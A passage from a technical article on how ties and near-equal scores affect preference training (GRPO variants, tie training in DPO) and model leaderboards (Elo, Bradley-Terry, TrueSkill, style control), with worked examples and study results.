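The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The close group's advantages are then −0.015, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.015, a twentieth of those in the spread-out group. A variant called Dr. GRPO uses this remedy and also drops an adjustment for length.

Wang and colleagues object that smaller updates do not remove the policy's tendency to optimize for unreliable score differences. This is true, but RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much a small difference in reward can change the policy. If the penalty's constant β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing the 0.83 output rather than the 0.80 output by exp(0.03/0.1), or about 1.35. For rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the factor is about 400.

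However, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that dividing puts the advantages from different prompts on a similar scale, which makes updates less variable and training more stable. Without it, prompts with widely spread scores dominate the updates, even if the reward model just happens to use a wider range for some topics.

Experiments so far suggest that the effect depends on the type of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that leaving out the division helped when rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested variants of GRPO on school mathematics with a model of about one billion parameters. Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of the problems in two runs, while standard GRPO solved 52.6% in one run. The difference between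 the methods was about as large as the variation between runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation may matter so little with right-or-wrong rewards because the standard deviation varies little between groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that it is always between 0.354 and 0.535 in a group of eight with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Continuous scores have no such limit, and the factor is 20 for the two groups of four above.

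The same paper analyzes a compromise, which is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch consists of those two groups, and the developer subtracts each group's mean before calculating the standard deviation, the highest advantage is 0.09 in the close group and 1.89 in the other. The overall scale remains stable from batch to batch, and the close group still has little weight.

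### Skipping groups and setting thresholds

A developer can also drop groups whose outputs have nearly equal rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, another variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every output has the same reward. This works with right-or-wrong rewards, but a scalar reward model almost never gives a whole group the same reward, so the developer has to choose a minimum spread of rewards for keeping a group.

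A minimum standard deviation of 0.02 would drop the close group with its four lengths. But if its lengths varied ten times as much, the standard deviation of its scores would be 0.11 and the group would stay in the data, although the outputs would still be equally good. Skipping groups also wastes the computation used to sample and score them.

A threshold on individual score gaps is more selective. A developer could compare the outputs in a group two at a time and count any gap smaller than ε as half a win for each output. With ε = 0.05, all four outputs in the close group have a win rate of one half, so none gets an advantage, while the spread-out group keeps its full range of win rates. This is the threshold from Rao and Kupper's model, applied to the reward model's scores instead of a rater's impressions.

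The threshold works poorly if the division by the standard deviation remains. With ε = 0.025, only the gap between 0.80 and 0.83 counts. The win rates are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, and after division the highest and lowest outputs have advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, so a gap barely over the threshold again gets full weight.

Rounding the scores has a similar problem. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.81 and 0.84 become equal, but 0.849 and 0.851 end up 0.1 apart. Any threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer has to reset it for each new reward model.

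### When a small gap is real

A small score gap does not always mean a small difference in quality. Two solutions to a problem may be identical except for a wrong sign in one, and a reward model that is barely sensitive to the sign will give them nearly the same score. If it scores the correct solution slightly higher, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores turns a weak signal into a strong update in the right direction. Most of the remedies reduce or remove that update.

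Small but real differences can also add up. If a reward model ranks close outputs correctly 55% of the time and its errors are random, the policy will slowly improve over thousands of prompts. The 54.7% accuracy for the closest pairs in the Llama 2 table might reflect a signal of this kind or a shared preference for length.

Before suppressing small score gaps, a developer can check whether they carry useful information by giving the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs from groups with close scores to raters who have time to verify facts and test code. About 400 pairs are enough to distinguish a 55% preference for the higher-scoring output from 50% by two standard errors. The developer should also compare the lengths and formatting of the two outputs. If the higher-scoring output is usually longer but careful raters choose it only half the time, the gaps mostly reflect the reward model's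 bias toward length. If raters choose it more than half the time even when the lengths are equal, suppressing the gaps would discard useful information.

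## Training on ties with balanced labels

A developer can also use near-equal pairs to teach a model which features to ignore. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call this tie training. It has two steps:

1. Collect pairs of outputs that are equally good but differ in other ways, such as length or tone.
2. Add them to the ordinary preference data with balanced labels, either by flipping a fair coin to name each winner or by including every pair in both orders.

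The training loss stays the same, whereas DPO-RK, DPO-D and TODO need a loss with a separate tie outcome.

### The weights that DPO learns

The theory uses a log-linear policy, in which the probability of an output is proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a list of the output's features and θ is a list of weights. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good the output is, and the rest are spurious.

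Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. For each labelled pair, let c be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and s the winner's length minus the loser's. If a and b are the changes that DPO makes to the two weights, each multiplied by DPO's constant β, the reward gap is

g = a c + b s

and the loss is −log σ(g). When the gap is small,

−log σ(g) ≈ log 2 − g/2 + g²/8

Averaging this over the data and setting its slopes to zero gives two conditions, where E is the average over pairs:

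E(c²) a + E(cs) b = 2 E(c)

E(cs) a + E(s²) b = 2 E(s)

Suppose that E(c²) and E(s²) are both 1, E(cs) is 0.5, and winners lead on average by 0.12 in quality and 0.08 in length. The solution is a = 0.213 and b = 0.053, so one extra unit of length is worth a quarter of a unit of quality. As with reward models, more data of the same kind does not change these weights.

Solving for b shows where the length weight comes from:

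b = 2 [E(s) − E(c) E(cs) / E(c²)] / [E(s²) − E(cs)² / E(c²)]

One source is mean bias, meaning that winners are longer on average. If length and quality differences were unrelated, so that E(cs) was 0, mean bias alone would give b = 0.16. The other source is leakage, the correlation between length and quality. If winners were no longer than losers on average but E(cs) was still 0.5, b would be −0.16. In the example, the two effects partly cancel. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that either source gives the spurious feature a nonzero weight unless the two cancel exactly.

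### What balanced ties add

In a tied pair, c is 0. Balanced labels make s positive as often as negative, so the term −g/2 cancels out and leaves only g²/8, which here is b²s²/8. Ties therefore penalize the length weight and do not directly affect the quality weight. In the paper's terms, they add curvature only along spurious directions.

If a quarter of the data consists of ties that differ by one unit of length, the conditions become

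0.75a + 0.375b = 0.18

0.375a + b = 0.12

and the solution is a = 0.222 and b = 0.037. Larger shares of ties reduce the length weight further:

| Share of ties | Quality weight a | Length weight b | b / a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.213 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.222 | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.229 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.235 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

The quality weight a rises because the first condition still requires a + 0.5b = 0.24. The dataset needs some clear pairs, because training only on ties would bring b to zero and leave a undetermined.

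Ties with a wider contrast work better. If the outputs in the ties differed by two units of length instead of one, a 25% share would reduce b to 0.019. For several spurious features of equal spread, the paper gives an upper limit on the share of the spurious weight that remains:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of clear pairs, λ is the average squared difference in a spurious feature among clear pairs, and σ² is the same average among ties. If 25% of pairs are ties and λ equals σ², at most 75% of the weight remains. In the example, 69% remains.

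These results depend on two assumptions. The local-regime assumption is that reward gaps stay well below 1, so a straight line can approximate the logistic curve. The approximation is off by less than 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and by up to 0.12 for gaps up to 2. The stability assumption is that adding ties does not strengthen the data's overall push towards spurious features, after accounting for correlations between features. This always holds when there is only one spurious feature, but a badly chosen set of ties could violate it when there are several.

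### When raters use the spurious feature

The theory also assumes that preferences ignore spurious features, so changing an output's length without changing its quality would never change a rater's choice. If this were strictly true, training on ties might have nothing to correct. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry curve on quality alone, and the model can observe quality exactly. Winners are then longer only to the extent that length correlates with quality, by an average of 0.06 in the example. Mean bias and leakage cancel exactly, and b is zero.

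One of the paper's simulations comes close to this case. Its artificial raters used only causal features. The spurious weight rose at first and then drifted down, but it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 training steps. Another simulation with such raters capped the total size of the weights. Accuracy stayed just below 50% when the spurious correlation was reversed, even with 50,000 training pairs. The cap may be part of the reason, because it favours spreading weight over correlated features.

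The model can also give length spurious weight when it has only an imperfect measure of quality, because length then helps predict the label even if raters ignore it. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up, builds its artificial data this way.

Raters' habits are a more direct source of the weight on length. If raters pick the longer of two near-equal outputs, the assumption that preferences ignore length is false. The equations for a and b still apply because they use only averages of the feature differences. But the raters' preferences include length, so the weight on length is an error only by the developer's standard of what should count.

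Balanced ties only partly counteract such a habit. In the mixed dataset from the discussion of reward models, the raters' habit gave length a weight of 0.62. Adding balanced ties until they make up a quarter of the data lowers that weight only to 0.40, because the habitual labels are still in the dataset. To correct those labels, the developer would have to know which pairs were near-equal.

### Experiments

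Moya, Semendinger and colleagues built their own datasets, so they knew which features were spurious. They trained models on data in which these features correlated with quality, then tested the models with the correlation removed or reversed.

Their linear models had five causal and five spurious features, and the spurious features varied five times as much in the ties as in the clear pairs. As the formula predicts, the spurious weights shrank to about 64% of their original size with 10% ties and to about 17% with 50%. When reward gaps were too large for the local regime, the simple equations underestimated the spurious weights, and the researchers had to correct for the flattening of the logistic curve.

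They next trained small neural networks on features that a fixed random function had mixed together. Without ties, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, it reached about 70%, but the benefit appeared only in the larger training sets.

For the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with quality. The researchers compared ties that differed greatly in the spurious features ("informative" ties) with ties that differed little:

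| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The researchers describe the share of ties as 30%. The paper gives α as 0.3, which by its own definition would mean 70% ties.

The models trained with ties also had more training data, because the researchers added the ties to the full set of clear pairs. They give two reasons to think the extra data doesn't explain the improvement. More clear pairs did not help the neural networks, and the two kinds of ties gave different results with the same amount of data. The second reason is good evidence that the amount of data doesn't explain the ten-point gap between the two kinds of ties (77% and 87%). It doesn't apply to the 13-point gap between no ties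 and uninformative ties, where the only evidence comes from the neural networks, a different kind of model from Llama. Training Llama on an equal number of additional clear pairs would test whether extra data explains that gap.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties differ in how much they teach. Moya, Matlia and colleagues start from the average slope for coin-flip labels, as in the discussion of reward models, but take it with respect to the spurious weights:

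(β/2) tanh(m/2) d

Here m is the gap between the rewards that the model currently gives the two outputs, and d lists their differences in spurious features. If the model already scores the outputs equally, m is 0 and training on the tie does not change the model on average.

Training on a tie can even make the model more dependent on spurious features. Suppose a model gives each unit of length a weight of 0.5 and each emoji a weight of 0.2. In one tie, output A is a unit longer and output B has one more emoji, so A scores 0.3 higher. Training narrows this gap by lowering the length weight and raising the emoji weight, say to 0.45 and 0.25. If outputs in the dataset typically differ by one unit of length but by three emojis, a change in the emoji weight affects the reward gap more than an equal change in the length weight. The researchers measure reliance by the average squared contribution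 of spurious features to the reward gap. If length and emojis are uncorrelated, this measure rises from 0.61 to 0.77 in the example.

They propose two ways of choosing ties, both of which require a model already trained on the clear pairs. One estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce this reliance. This requires computing the slope of the loss on every tie and estimating how the whole model would adjust. The other takes less computation and picks the ties with the largest reward gaps, regardless of which output scores higher. A tie with a larger gap pushes the model harder. If the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data, it is also more likely to push the model in the right direction.

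In linear models, the estimated influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, including every tie estimated to increase reliance. A model trained with 100 ties chosen by reward gap was as accurate under a reversed correlation as one trained with about 300 randomly chosen ties.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, each with 5,000 clear pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One was a new version of the hotel task with seven spurious features. In the other, a safe answer was always better than an unsafe one, and in training the safe answer usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. To make a tie, they copied the better output and replaced its spurious hotel details or removed its emojis.

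| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5% with the correlation reversed and 73.4% with it removed. Accuracy rose in both tests when training included ties. The second test matters because a model that had learned to prefer worse-looking hotels would also do well on the first.

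Despite its benefit, training on ties can lower accuracy when the spurious feature predicts the answer. Adding all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji pairs like those in training, but hardly changed it on the corresponding hotel pairs.

These models learned from clear pairs and ties together, starting from the original Llama. Continuing to train a model that had already learned from the clear pairs also improved accuracy, but did not make the model less sensitive to spurious details. With all 2,000 hotel ties, the average squared reward gap between equally good hotels fell from 27.4 to 0.5 after training from the original Llama, but rose to 32.8 after continued training. A developer who uses ties to repair a finished model should therefore measure these gaps as well as accuracy.

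Selected ties also gave better results than random ties in a single run with the larger model Qwen3-4B. With the hotel correlation reversed, accuracy was 62.6% with 500 ties chosen by reward gap and 27.2% with random ties. This extends the original finding to another task and model family but is not an independent replication, because three of the four researchers also worked on the first paper. Neither paper tests tie training on natural preference data, where nobody knows in advance which features are spurious.

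### Neutral pairs from other prompts

A related method, RRM, avoids having to find two equally good answers. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues describe it, it takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. If the prompt is about tax, for example, a cake recipe and a running plan are both useless. The recipe may be longer or better formatted, but the tie label trains the reward model not to score it higher for that. The developer doesn't have to know which features are spurious.

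RRM gives half-and-half labels to pairs of answers that are both irrelevant to the prompt. The theory of tie training doesn't cover these pairs, because two such answers, for example a recipe and a running plan, differ in content as well as style. A neural reward model might also learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. Moya, Matlia and colleagues used artificial responses without prompts, so they did not test RRM's pairs.

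### Finding outputs that are really equal

The main objection to tie training is that it seems to need the judgement that is missing. If raters label the training data after a quick look, a model learns to produce whatever looks good at a glance. To build ties, the developer needs pairs that are equally good, but can only find pairs that look equally good after a careful check, and careful judges may make some of the same mistakes as hurried ones.

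The researchers accept that tie training cannot take a model beyond the most careful judgement available, but they think it can reduce the weight on features that fool evaluators only at a quick look. They intend it for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct preferences, not to correct mistaken preferences. They also argue that ties need not be exact, and those in their neural-network and hotel experiments were only approximate.

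How much errors matter depends on whether they favour one kind of output. The example with 25% ties and one unit of length gives the following weights:

| What the supposed ties are really like | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| No ties in the data | 0.213 | 0.053 |
| Equal in quality | 0.222 | 0.037 |
| Half a unit apart in quality, with the longer output better as often as worse | 0.201 | 0.045 |
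| Longer output always worse by half a unit | 0.200 | 0.070 |

Random errors make the ties less useful, but the length weight still falls. The last row describes judges who like length so much that a longer answer seems equal to a better, shorter one. Choosing the winner by coin flip does not remove this bias, because it affects which pairs count as ties. Balanced labels therefore teach the model to trade quality for length in the same way, and the length weight ends up higher than with no ties.

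This matters for the most readily available ties, the pairs that raters have marked "equal". The researchers suggest that developers who now discard these pairs use them for tie training. But if the raters favor longer outputs, the longer output in these pairs will tend to be slightly worse.

A developer with enough time could instead inspect each near-equal pair and label the better output. The researchers argue that this takes more work and is riskier, since a judge with even a slight preference for length will choose the longer output too often. A developer could also collect pairs in which the better output is the shorter one. These correct a length preference faster, but the developer has to know about the preference beforehand, and too many such pairs would train the model to penalize long answers. The push from balanced ties, by contrast, fades as the length weight approaches zero.

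The researchers suggest asking a language model to change many things about an answer without changing its quality, then having people or other models check the result. Checking an edited copy is easier than comparing two unrelated answers, because the checker knows exactly what changed. Padding still has to be added carefully, because repeating an explanation can make an answer worse.

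## Ties in rankings and benchmarks

Public leaderboards rank language models by collecting votes on pairs of outputs and converting the votes into ratings. Many voters see no difference between the outputs, so a leaderboard needs a rule for ties. Most of these rules come from how rating systems for games handle draws.

### How a draw changes a rating

Elo, the chess system, uses the two models' ratings to calculate an expected score for model A:

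E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the battle, A's rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score, and K scales the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A draw therefore moves unequal ratings closer together and leaves equal ratings unchanged.

A Bradley-Terry leaderboard uses the same logistic curve but can fit all the votes at once. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain that Arena's version counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 battles against B, loses 25 and ties 30. Counting ties this way makes the score 60 to 40, which puts A 70 points ahead on the Elo scale. Dropping the ties makes the score 45 to 25 and the lead 102 points. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison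 Graphs* (2026) splits ties the same way and offers Davidson's model as an alternative.

TrueSkill, a system designed for matching players on Xbox Live, describes each model's skill by a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation σ. A model's performance in a single battle varies around its skill with standard deviation β. A wins if its performance exceeds B's by more than a draw margin ε, and the battle is a draw if the two performances differ by less than that:

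P(A wins) = 1 − Φ((ε − (r_A − r_B)) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The margin plays the same role as the threshold in Rao and Kupper's model. After each battle, TrueSkill updates both bell curves by Bayes' rule. The table shows how the higher-rated model's rating changes in an example for each system:

| Result for the higher-rated model | Elo (100 points ahead, K = 20) | TrueSkill (27 against 23, σ = 2, β = 4, ε = 2.4) |
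|---|---|---|
| Win | +7.2 | +0.41 |
| Draw | −2.8 | −0.38 |
| Loss | −12.8 | −0.97 |

In Elo, a draw between two equally rated competitors leaves both ratings unchanged. In TrueSkill, it leaves the means unchanged but lowers σ, the uncertainty in each rating, for example from 2.0 to 1.9.

A single tie parameter fits Arena's votes poorly. Ameli and colleagues analysed 1.37 million comparisons between 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. The original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors above 10% when predicting ties. Giving each pair of models its own tie parameter, which combines a contribution from each model, reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude. The leading models kept stable ranks under all the statistical models the researchers compared, while the ranks of weaker ones varied more.

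### Do draws mean that two models are equal?

Elo and similar rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were draws. The researchers went through the battles in order and used four rating systems to predict whether each one would be a win, a loss or a draw. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws.

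In relative terms, ignoring draws raised accuracy by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (an Elo-like system that tracks uncertainty) and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search battles, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more common on the easiest prompts (a risk ratio of 1.37) and on the most objective ones (1.35). The difference between the competing models' ratings had little effect. The risk ratio stayed close to 1 except in the 10% of battles with the largest differences, where it fell to between 0.89 and 0.96. The researchers conclude that draws depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally able.

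Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were more common between closely matched models. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one of the two answers). It was 21.1% among those pairs in which the stronger model won no more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the stronger model's share of decisive votes above 50% was −0.575.

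The two studies probably count different votes as ties. Arena gives voters four options: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that 18.7% of votes in 1.8 million battles were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad". Together these make 35.7%, which is in the middle of Tang and colleagues' range, whereas Lee's 11.4% is lower than the share for "tie" alone. Tang and colleagues therefore seem to have included "both are bad" votes and Lee seems to have left them out, though neither paper states this for its Arena data.

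"Tie" and "both are bad" votes should not be pooled, because they measure different things. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change. Voters had apparently become harder to satisfy without changing which answer they preferred.

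If a leaderboard counts both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as draws, the gap between two models shrinks when voters become stricter and choose "both are bad" more often. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, as they did in 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the stronger model's lead falls from about 77 Elo points to 68.

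The samples also differ. Tang and colleagues report the share of all battles, while Lee reports a median over 34 pairs of models, counting each pair once. Lee probably used the 33,000 conversations released in July 2023 by LMSYS (2023), which then ran Arena. Many of Lee's pairs were unevenly matched. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes. In Tang and colleagues' data, by contrast, the rating systems picked the winner of decisive text battles only about 61% of the time, which suggests that most opponents were closely matched.

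A study of mostly close opponents would find almost no relationship between how closely matched two models are and how often they tie, even if Davidson's model were exactly right. Under Davidson's model, if equal models tie 35% of the time, a model that wins 62% of the battles that don't end in a tie still ties 34% of the time, and one that wins 82% of them ties 29% of the time.

Lee's correlation uses one average per pair, so it can be high even if closeness is a poor predictor of whether a single battle ends in a tie. It also includes few close pairs. In the main analysis, only six of the 34 have a win rate below 60%, and the appendix that reports the tie rates implies even fewer.

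The findings are compatible if draws between similar models depend mostly on the prompt and become rarer when one model is much stronger. The gain from ignoring draws does not prove that they carry no information. Counting a draw as half a win for each model understates the gap between them, as half-and-half labels do, so Tang and colleagues' result may reflect a problem with the half-win rule rather than with using ties at all.

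### How many judgements a comparison needs

To tell whether one model is really preferred to another, a researcher needs enough decisive votes to distinguish its win rate from 50%. The approximate number is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists: 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

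| True win rate | Decisive votes for 80% power | Decisive votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |

Lee uses the same formula with 90% power, which is why the estimate of 1,051 votes at a 55% win rate is higher. The six close Arena pairs had a median win rate of 57.2%, which requires 506 decisive votes. Close pairs are also common outside chat. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the models' code, 41% of model pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and the median such pair needed about 1,364 votes.

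These numbers leave out ties. If 21.1% of votes are ties, it takes about 990 votes to get 780 decisive ones. If 35.7% of votes are "tie" or "both are bad", it takes about 1,210.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin before choosing a sample size. In the worked example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 leads to a plan for 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the study could need a hundred votes or many thousands. A researcher would be safer choosing the smallest difference that matters and basing the sample size on that.

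The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If every two votes have a correlation ρ, the number needed rises from n to

n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ)

With n = 1,051, a correlation of only 0.001 makes the target unreachable, because nρ is greater than 1. Lee checked for correlation among votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But more than 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so Lee could hardly have detected any.

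### How a habit becomes a ranking

Suppose two models are equally good, but model A always writes longer answers. In 60% of their battles, the answers are near-equal and the judge, which never calls a tie, picks the longer one 68.7% of the time, the rate in PRIMEAPE for pairs that annotators had called a tie. In the other 40%, one answer is clearly better and each model wins half the time. Model A's win rate is

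0.6 × 68.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 61.2%

This gives model A a lead of 79 Elo points even though its outputs are no better. About 160 votes would be enough to detect the lead with 80% power.

A judge's habit of favoring model A on near-equal pairs can also hide A's weakness. A would still break even if it won only 22% of the battles with a clear difference in quality. If the judge called every near-equal pair a tie, A would score 50% when the models were equally good, and below 50% if it lost more than half of the clear battles.

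### Correcting for length and style

Arena's correction, style control, adds properties of the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = r_A − r_B + γ × (difference in style)

The regression estimates the weight γ together with the ratings. Arena's first proposed version has separate weights for length in tokens and for the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. According to LMArena, the ranking changed when Arena applied these controls. Other leaderboards now make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, markdown and loading time, since voters might prefer the answer that loads first.

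In the example above, a length effect of 0.457 accounts for model A's whole lead. The regression can't estimate this effect from A's battles alone, because A's answers are always longer and the lead could equally come from A's quality. The estimate has to come from battles between other models, on the assumption that it also applies to A.

That assumption fails if voters use length mainly when they see no difference in quality. Suppose the regression learns the 0.457 from a mixture in which 60% of pairs are near-equal, and then applies it to other models that always write longer answers but are no better than their opponents:

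| Near-equal pairs in the model's battles | Win rate before correction | Win rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55.6% | 44% |
| 60% | 61.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 66.8% | 56% |

All three corrected win rates should be 50%. The correction is too strong for a model that faces many clearly better or worse opponents and too weak for one that usually faces opponents of similar quality. A leaderboard could reduce this error by estimating separate length weights for pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are not, but it would need a measure of quality that does not come from the same votes.

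When longer answers are better because they contain more information, the style-control regression assigns part of that advantage to style and removes it from the rating. Arena calls style control a first step, and the method also can't correct for unmeasured properties such as flattery or a confident tone.

With an LLM judge, researchers can instead use human ratings as the standard. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that a judge's underlying score for a pair is

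Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ × X

where X lists properties such as length and sentiment. Thresholds then turn each score into a win, a tie or a loss, much as in Rao and Kupper's model. The researchers estimate γ from a small number of human labels and remove only the part of the judge's preference that people don't share. They warn that eliminating a feature valued by both people and judges could make the two agree less.

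In the PRIMEAPE results, the size of a length correction depends heavily on the standard chosen. Across all criteria, Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and annotators in 60.2%. Correcting the judges' rate to 50% would remove about 15 percentage points, while correcting it to the annotators' rate would remove about five. The smaller correction is right if people prefer longer answers because they are better, but if people also pick the longer answer when they see no difference, it leaves that habit in the ranking.

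### Ties in tests of judges and metrics

Ties also affect how researchers measure the quality of an LLM judge. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, and with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

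GPT-4 agrees with human raters less often when ties are included, partly because guessing is right half the time with two possible answers but only a third of the time with three. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scores 70% without ties and 49% with them. The 70% figure covers only pairs on which both GPT-4 and the human raters had a preference, so developers should not expect it on near-equal pairs.

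When ties are allowed, agreement between people and a judge depends heavily on how often each calls a tie. If people call ties on a share t₁ of pairs and the judge on a share t₂, they can agree on at most 1 − |t₁ − t₂| of the pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people called ties on 14% to 18% of pairs in a collection of argument comparisons, while the tie rate for LLM judges reached 74% in one setting. Agreement there could be no higher than about 44%, even if the judge matched people on every pair it did not call a tie. PRIMEAPE's judges, by contrast, called too few ties.

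A tie in a judge's scores may also come from a coarse scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines a judge that scored answers one at a time and used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. The researchers then had the judge directly compare the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better according to their reference. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show.

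Automatic metrics for translation usually have the reverse problem. They produce scores with many decimal places, so they almost never tie, while human raters often give two translations the same score. In *Ties Matter* (2023), Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed to count a correctly predicted tie as a success:

accuracy = (pairs ranked in the same order + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

Tie calibration treats any two outputs whose metric scores differ by no more than ε as tied. The researcher tries different values of ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

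Suppose human raters tie on 30 of 100 pairs, and a metric that never produces ties ranks 56 of the other 70 correctly. Its accuracy over all 100 pairs is 56%. If score differences of at most ε are counted as ties, a suitable ε might make the metric match 18 of the 30 human ties, but also turn 8 correctly ranked pairs into ties. Accuracy would then rise to 66%, although the metric's scores are the same as before.

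The metrics competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, adopted tie calibration in 2023. Tang and colleagues use a similar procedure for rating systems. They predict a draw when two models' expected scores differ by no more than ε, choose ε on the first 5% of the battles, and test it on the rest. Choosing ε on the test pairs would make accuracy look better than it would be on new ones. The best ε also depends on how often raters declare ties, so it may not suit another group of raters.

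Tie calibration does little to correct a metric's preference for longer outputs. If a metric adds points for length, two equally good outputs of similar length will score within the tie threshold ε of each other, but two of very different length may not. Raising ε enough to tie them would also tie pairs that differ in quality.
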